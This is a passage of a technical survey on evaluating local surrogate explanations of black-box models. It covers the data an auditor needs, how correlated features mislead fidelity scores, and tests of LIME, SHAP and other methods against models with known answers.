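A shortage of nearby records limits testing as well as fitting. Suppose the region an explanation covers holds 0.1% of the data. A test set of 2,000 held-out records will then have two records in that region on average, and about 14% of such regions will have none. With two records, label agreement can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Getting 100 records in the region would take a test set of about 100,000. A tester with unrestricted access to the black box can instead generate as many points as needed.

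An analyst can always take the 50 nearest records, however far away they are. In a dataset of 2,000, these make up 2.5% of the records, which is 25 times the intended 0.1%. If the records are evenly spread over two features, the region becomes five times as wide. With ten features it becomes only 1.4 times as wide, but the original region was hardly local, because a cube that holds 0.1% of evenly spread data in ten dimensions spans half the range of every feature.

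Pooling targets gives a more precise average. Two records for each of 250 targets make 500 comparisons. If the comparisons are independent and the average agreement is 90%, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points. But the average does not show how the errors are distributed, which matters to the customers who receive the explanations. An average of 90% could mean that every explanation is wrong for a tenth of its region, or that a tenth of the explanations are wrong everywhere.

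### How much data an outside auditor needs

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, analyse this problem for an auditor outside the company that runs the model. In their example, the company screens job applicants. The auditor receives a random sample of applicants with the company's decisions and explanations, but cannot submit invented applicants to the model.

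An explanation in their framework consists of a region $R_x$ around the target and a simple classifier $g_x$ that should match the black box inside it. Its local loss is the share of people in the region for whom the two disagree:

$$L(x)=\Pr_{x'\sim\mu}\bigl[g_x(x')\neq f(x')\mid x'\in R_x\bigr],$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution of real applicants. The auditor sets a threshold $\gamma$, say 10%, and wants to know what share of explanations have a local loss of at least $\gamma$. This distinguishes a few terrible explanations from many mediocre ones, which an average cannot do.

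The difficulty depends on how many people each region contains. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg call the share of $\mu$ inside $R_x$ the local mass and the smallest local mass of any explanation the locality, $\lambda$. A smaller $\lambda$ thus means more local explanations. They prove that an auditor can succeed with a number of records of the order of

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon_2^2}+\frac{1}{\lambda\gamma^2\varepsilon_1^2},$$

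apart from logarithmic factors. Here $\varepsilon_1$ is the tolerated relative error in the threshold and $\varepsilon_2$ the tolerated error in the estimated share. Their procedure splits the sample in two and uses the second half to test the explanations given for the first.

With $\gamma=0.1$, $\varepsilon_1=0.1$, $\varepsilon_2=0.01$ and $\lambda=0.001$, distinguishing a local loss of 10% from one of 9% or 11% takes about $1/0.01^2 = 10{,}000$ records in the region. Only one record in a thousand falls there, so the full sample needs about ten million. The first term adds only 10,000 more records.

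The lower bound concerns the best that any auditor could do. An auditor might hope to get by with very few records per region by combining many rough estimates. Two records already help with the two situations above. If every explanation is wrong for a tenth of its region, both records will disagree with their explanation 1% of the time. If a tenth of the explanations are wrong everywhere, both will disagree 10% of the time. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg rule out this escape in general by constructing black boxes for which a handful of records in a region carries no information about the answer. For small tolerances, writing $\varepsilon$ for the larger of the two, any auditor with at most

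$$\frac{c_0}{\varepsilon\,\lambda^{1-c_1\varepsilon}}$$

records will be wrong at least a third of the time for some black box and some set of explanations, where $c_0$ and $c_1$ are fixed constants. The requirement therefore grows almost in proportion to $1/\lambda$, as in the upper bound. This is a worst case, and an auditor who faces a simple black box may need far fewer records.

When data has many features, the region where a linear explanation is accurate can contain almost none of the data. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg place the data on three concentric spheres, with one label on the middle sphere and the other label on the inner and outer ones. They show that any linear explanation of a point on the outer sphere, applied within a ball, either has a local loss of at least 1/6 or covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of the data, where $d$ is the number of features. That limit is one record in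 19,683 with ten features and about one in 70 trillion with 30, so with 30 features no sample of real people would contain a second person in the region.

These results do not apply to a tester who can query the black box freely. Such a tester can draw 10,000 points inside the region, and the number of points needed no longer depends on $\lambda$. But the local loss is an average over real applicants in the region, and uniformly drawn points give a different average. Queries return only the black box's outputs, so the tester also needs a way to generate realistic applicants inside the region, and checking that generator requires nearby records, which are scarce. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that auditors need access to more than decisions and explanations, possibly including the training data.

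### Plausible records or hypothetical inputs

Li and colleagues prefer real test points when the purpose is to understand how a model performs the task it was trained for. Features in large datasets often depend on one another, and adding noise to each feature independently ignores those dependencies, so many of the resulting test points are unlike the training data. A black box can behave erratically on such inputs. A surrogate then scores higher for copying erratic behaviour that hardly any applicant will encounter, and it may fit realistic cases less well as a result.

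In *MASALA*, Anwar, Griffiths and colleagues distrust generated test points for a similar reason. Their method fits a linear surrogate to training records that share the target's linear trends. They score each surrogate only at its target, using 20 held-out records per dataset as targets. This avoids generated points but leaves the surrogate untested around the target.

The case for generated points is strongest for what-if questions. The refused clerk wants to know what would happen if their income rose and everything else stayed the same. In the records, people who earn more tend to be older. Suppose age and income rose together exactly, and the black box used only income. A surrogate that used only age could then match the black box on every held-out record, yet predict that a raise would make no difference to the clerk. Only a point that changes income without changing age would reveal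 the mistake, and the records contain no such point.

Records also describe past applicants, but the model will have to handle new ones, possibly including unusual cases such as a 24-year-old with a doctorate. A stress test may even need impossible inputs, for instance to check what the model does when a clerk accidentally types a minus sign.

A single score that mixes these purposes is hard to interpret. If 73% of the test points are impossible, as with Burger's noise, a surrogate with a squared disagreement of 0.005 on possible inputs and 0.05 on impossible ones has an overall score of 0.038, which overstates its disagreement on real people. Separate scores for held-out records, single-feature changes and deliberate stress tests avoid this problem, and the last two require only extra queries.

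Burger applies the same distinction to the third experiment. LIME's higher disagreement on nearby census records therefore does not show which of the six samplers would give the best surrogate for someone asking how a different job or a shorter working week would change the forest's prediction.

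## Whether the surrogate with the higher score gives the better explanation

People use a surrogate for its coefficients or rules, but a fidelity score measures only how closely its outputs match the model's. When inputs are correlated, surrogates with very different coefficients can produce nearly the same outputs, and the one with the higher score may be the one that identifies the wrong feature as important.

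### Equal outputs from different features

Suppose a lender's applicants have an income $x_1$ and savings $x_2$, both scaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of $\rho=0.9$. If the black box and the surrogate are both linear, and their coefficients differ by $u$ for income and $v$ for savings, their mean squared disagreement is

$$u^2+v^2+2\rho uv.$$

If a surrogate gives income too much weight and savings too little, $u$ and $v$ have opposite signs, so the last term cancels most of the error.

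| Black box | Surrogate | $R^2$, correlated test points | $R^2$, independent test points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income + savings | 1.9 × income | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Income + savings | 1.9 × savings | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Income | 0.5 × income | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Income | 0.9 × savings | 0.81 | −0.81 |

In the first two rows, the black box uses both features equally. One surrogate uses only income and the other only savings, yet their scores are identical. Testing them on points where the two features vary independently shows that both are poor surrogates, but still doesn't distinguish between them.

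In the last two rows, the black box ignores savings, yet the surrogate based on savings has the higher fidelity on correlated test points. The other surrogate uses the right feature but gives it half theorrect slope, as can happen under a strong ridge penalty. On independent test points, the ranking reverses. An applicant who trusted the higher score on correlated points would try to save more, which would not change the black box's output.

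*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) uses the term "Rashomon set" for models that make similar predictions on one set of inputs, and notes that they may diverge on other inputs. The surrogates from Burger's repeated draws are a mild example, because the top feature changed for 8% of people while average fidelity stayed the same.

Correlation can also change which explanation method scores best. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, turned each explanation into a predictor by drawing one curve per feature and adding the curves, fitting only a constant. They then measured how well the sum reproduced the black box on unseen data.

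When features are independent, the best possible sum of single-feature curves provably comes from partial dependence plots, which show the average output as one feature is set to each of its values. SHAP came slightly behind in experiments with independent features but led on real datasets with dependent ones. Its curves average over records that have a given feature value, so they can pick up structure that partial dependence misses when features depend on each other. The ranking therefore depends on the data as well as the methods.

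### Tests against known answers

An analyst can check the features in an explanation directly by applying the explanation method to a model whose features are already known, such as a shallow decision tree or a linear regression. The method queries the model as if it were a black box, and the analyst compares the features in the explanation with those the model uses. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, calls this a white-box model check and lists 12 references for it.

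Lahiri and Edakunni ran such a test with shallow decision trees. They treated the features on the target's path through the tree as the true explanation. They then took the top half of the features by attribution from LMTE and LIME and measured recall, the share of the true features in that half.

| Dataset | LMTE | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Breast | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Heart | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Pima | 0.82 | 0.98 |

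LMTE led LIME by 0.06 to 0.09 on own-neighbourhood fidelity for these datasets, where the black boxes were random forests. In the comparison on shallow trees, that lead nearly disappears on Breast and Heart, and LIME is far ahead on Pima. Comparing the two rankings properly would require measuring fidelity on the shallow trees too.

A recall score of 0.75 is also only midway between chance and perfection, because picking half the features at random would recover half the true ones on average. Recall doesn't penalise irrelevant features in the selected half. LMTE may be at a disadvantage because its surrogate can split the data on a feature and then give that feature little weight in the leaf. The user would see the feature in the path, but a test based on attributions would miss it.

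LORE_sa's developers ran a much larger test, with 1,400 synthetic datasets of 10,000 records each. The datasets had between 2 and 128 features, some informative and some pure noise. For half the datasets, the black box was a set of rules extracted from a decision tree, and the true explanation was the rule that covered the target. For the other half, the black box was a linear model, and the true explanation came from the gradient at the nearest part of the decision boundary. They scored each explanation by F1, where precision is the share of the listed features that are relevant.

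LORE_sa beat the other methods with up to 16 features. With more, it was about level with LIME and SHAP on the rule-based models and slightly behind them on the linear ones. Its high fidelity on its own neighbourhoods in real data is therefore a poor guide to which method finds the right features when there are many.

Even the lead on small problems may be partly due to the scoring, which counted any feature with a non-zero weight as part of an explanation. If the rule being explained uses 3 of 16 features, an attribution method that ranks those three far above the rest but gives all 16 some weight gets an F1 of only 0.32, while an explanatory rule that lists just those three gets 1.

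### Additive explanations of additive models

LIME and SHAP express a prediction as a sum of contributions from individual features, so they should explain a model well when the model is itself such a sum. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, tested this on 2,000 synthetic formulas and on models trained on real data. Their models were sums of terms, some involving several features. When a term combined two features, they compared its value with the sum of the contributions the explainer gave those two features.

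Errors grew for every method as the formulas gained features and interactions. Error on the real data was the cosine distance between the explained and true contributions, which is 0 when they are in the same proportions and 1 when they are unrelated. On three tabular datasets, LIME's error ranged from 0.71 to 0.95 for generalised additive models, which sum a smooth curve per term, and from 0.06 to 0.19 for additive neural networks. SHAP's error never exceeded 0.003 on these models.

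The definition of the true answer explains part of this gap. When a model is a sum of one-feature terms, a feature's SHAP value is its term minus that term's average, and Carmichael and Scheirer add the average back before comparing. SHAP should therefore be nearly perfect by construction. For LIME, they multiply each coefficient by the feature's value. For example, the true contribution for the parabola $f(x)=x^2$ at $x=1$ is 1. A linear surrogate with the correct slope of 2 gets a contribution of 2, which counts as wrong even though its intercept of $-1$ brings its prediction to the correct value of 1.

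This helps reconcile the result with *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), which proves that LIME treats each feature of an additive model separately and gives no weight to features the model does not use. LIME can therefore identify the right features in theory and still misreport how much each one contributes.

Carmichael and Scheirer also tested whether explainers whose contributions added up to more accurate predictions had more correct contributions. The rank correlation ranged from 0.20 to 1.00 across seven models, and they conclude that an explainer can predict accurately without being faithful. But the correlation was 0.8 or higher for four of the seven models, so the explainers that predicted more accurately usually had more correct contributions too. Some of these datasets had only four explainers, and in a ranking of four, swapping two neighbours lowers a perfect correlation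 to 0.8.

### Disagreement about the known answer

*Through the looking glass* (Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes external fidelity (agreement between outputs) from internal fidelity (agreement about how the model reaches its outputs). It tests four explanation methods on decision trees, linear models and naive Bayes classifiers trained on 14 datasets.

The method ACV explains predictions through a random forest fitted to the black box's outputs. Velmurugan and colleagues tuned this forest until its external fidelity was relatively high, yet ACV often missed the relevant features. For a linear regression on Facebook data, its precision and recall were both zero. Good agreement between the forest's outputs and the black box's therefore did not guarantee good precision and recall, although a test of feature importance may not suit ACV, which searches for small sets of features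 that suffice for a prediction.

SHAP was nearly perfect in Carmichael and Scheirer's test but did badly on many of the linear models tested by Velmurugan and colleagues. For a linear regression on student scores, its precision was 0.08 and LIME's was 1.00. Velmurugan and colleagues counted the features with the largest coefficients as the most important. In a linear model, SHAP multiplies the coefficient by the difference between the applicant's value and the average, so an applicant with an average income gets a SHAP value of zero for income, even if its coefficient is large. Both definitions of importance are reasonable, but the coefficient measures the effect of changing a feature, while the SHAP value measures the effect of its difference from the average.

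Velmurugan and colleagues' definition of feature importance for naive Bayes is harder to defend. This classifier multiplies the odds of a class by one likelihood ratio per feature, but they measure importance by the difference between the two likelihoods. A feature value with likelihoods of 0.02 and 0.001 multiplies the odds by 20, and one with likelihoods of 0.9 and 0.6 multiplies them by only 1.5. Their measure still makes the second far more important, because its difference is 0.3 and the first's is 0.019. LIME's precision of 0.06 for naive Bayes on the COMPAS data may therefore be weak evidence about LIME. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) avoids this problem by using log odds for both the explanation and the true answer.

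Scores that test the features on the black box itself can also disagree. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that common criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. These criteria include sufficiency, which measures how far the output falls when the model receives only the selected features, and comprehensiveness, which measures how far it falls without them.

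Suppose the black box gives an applicant a 0.9 probability of refusal. Its output is 0.7 with income alone and 0.8 with everything except income. It is 0.5 with savings alone and 0.7 with everything except savings. Income is the better explanation by sufficiency, since keeping only income lowers the output by 0.2, while keeping only savings lowers it by 0.4. Savings is better by comprehensiveness, since removing savings lowers the output by 0.2, while removing income lowers it by 0.1.

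Shanklin and colleagues argue that the choice of criterion has to be justified by the setting. Their case study is the notice in which US lenders must tell refused applicants the principal reasons for the refusal. Some criteria can be ruled out more generally. When Selbæk and Hammer deliberately damaged explanations, the damaged versions scored better than the intact ones on two established measures, complexity and sparseness.

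### From simple test models to complex ones

A common objection to all these tests is that nobody needs a surrogate for a shallow tree. Velmurugan and colleagues themselves warn that success on a simple model does not imply success on a complicated one. But Carmichael and Scheirer argue that a method that fails on additive models should not be expected to work on black boxes with more interactions.

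Their own results complicate this argument, because the explainers generally did worse on the generalised additive models than on the additive neural networks. A shallow tree can also be harder for a linear surrogate to approximate than a smooth network is, because the tree's output jumps at each threshold. A failure on a simple model is a reason to look for the cause, but it predicts failure on a complex model only if the same cause is present there.

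Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, instead derive the known answer from a trained neural network. In their test on tabular data, three features each take values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. A feature's true importance is the change in the network's output when that feature drops by one step. The altered input is still on the grid from which the training data came, so it resembles the inputs the network was trained on.

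This brings the test closer to real black boxes, although three features are still very few. It also adds another definition of importance. When the network is almost certain of its label, a single step barely changes the output, so every feature has a true importance near zero, even if a larger change would reverse the decision.

### Matching a network without its advantage

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues distinguish the features that drive a model's output from those responsible for the real outcome. Fidelity concerns only the model, but readers may assume that a faithful surrogate explains why the model predicts well. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh tests this assumption with a linearity score, the $R^2$ between a network's outputs and those of the linear surrogate that best fits them over the whole dataset.

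A surrogate for a network that predicts medical insurance costs had a fidelity score of 0.92. Measured against the actual costs, $R^2$ was 0.87 for the network, 0.78 for an ordinary linear regression and 0.67 for the surrogate. The surrogate matched the network closely but predicted costs worse than a linear model trained on them directly.

A surrogate with a fidelity of 0.92 misses 8% of the variance in the network's outputs. The network's advantage over linear regression is 9% of the variance in costs, so nearly all of that advantage could lie in the part the surrogate misses. A linear surrogate cannot reproduce an advantage that comes from curved relationships and interactions.

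It is more surprising that the surrogate scored below the linear regression. If the network's errors had been unrelated to the gap between network and surrogate, the surrogate would have scored about 0.80. The two kinds of error must have reinforced each other. It is unclear from one network on one dataset how often that happens.

In Eshbaugh's experiment on California house prices, fidelity was about 0.65 in both middle-income areas and the richest tenth, but the surrogate's typical error was well above the network's in the middle-income areas and below it in the richest. Fidelity still suits a refused applicant, who needs to know what the network does, including its mistakes. But because similar fidelity scores can accompany such different errors, they are a problem for an analyst who wants to learn from the surrogate what makes the network accurate.

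### How much a local explanation can tell

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask what a recipient could conclude from an explanation that is computed perfectly. The recipient knows only that the model belongs to some class $\mathcal{F}$, such as all decision trees. Let $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$ be the models in the class that give the observed output for the target, and $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$ those that also give the observed explanation. The explanation is informative if, for a random sample $S$ of other inputs,

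$$\Pr_S\bigl(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}|_S\subsetneq\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}|_S\bigr)>0.$$

In words, there must be some chance that the explanation rules out a pattern of outputs on the sample that the prediction alone allowed.

Gradients fail this test if the function can be any differentiable function. We can bend such a function in a tiny region around the target to give it any slope there, without changing its outputs on a finite sample. Gradients become informative if there is a limit on how fast the slope can change. For example, if the slope changes by at most 2 per unit, as it does for the parabola, the tangent line at the target differs from the function by at most $h^2$ at distance $h$.

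SHAP values are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative once the depth has a known limit. They are uninformative even for sums of one-feature trees of unlimited depth, although SHAP recovers every contribution in such a model exactly. A method can therefore pass a known-answer test perfectly and still allow no certain conclusion about any other input. Adding explanations for any finite number of targets does not change this.

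Correlated inputs cause a related problem. Günther and colleagues consider models that are constant within each cell of a grid, and two features that are always equal in the data. SHAP also queries the model on inputs where the two features differ. Changing the model only on those inputs can change the SHAP values without changing any prediction on real data, so the explanation again doesn't rule out any predictions the model might make on that data.

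The standard is strict because it requires certainty. If 99% of the applicants covered by a rule are refused, the rule is uninformative for trees of unlimited depth, since any finite sample could consist of exceptions, but at 100% it becomes informative. Most people would still find the 99% rule useful, and a fidelity score of 0.99 supports the same kind of probabilistic prediction about the next applicant from the tested neighbourhood. Günther and colleagues leave a version based on high probability to future work, and accept that uninformative explanations can still help with debugging. For high-stakes uses, they recommend accompanying the explanation with information about how complex or stable the model is.
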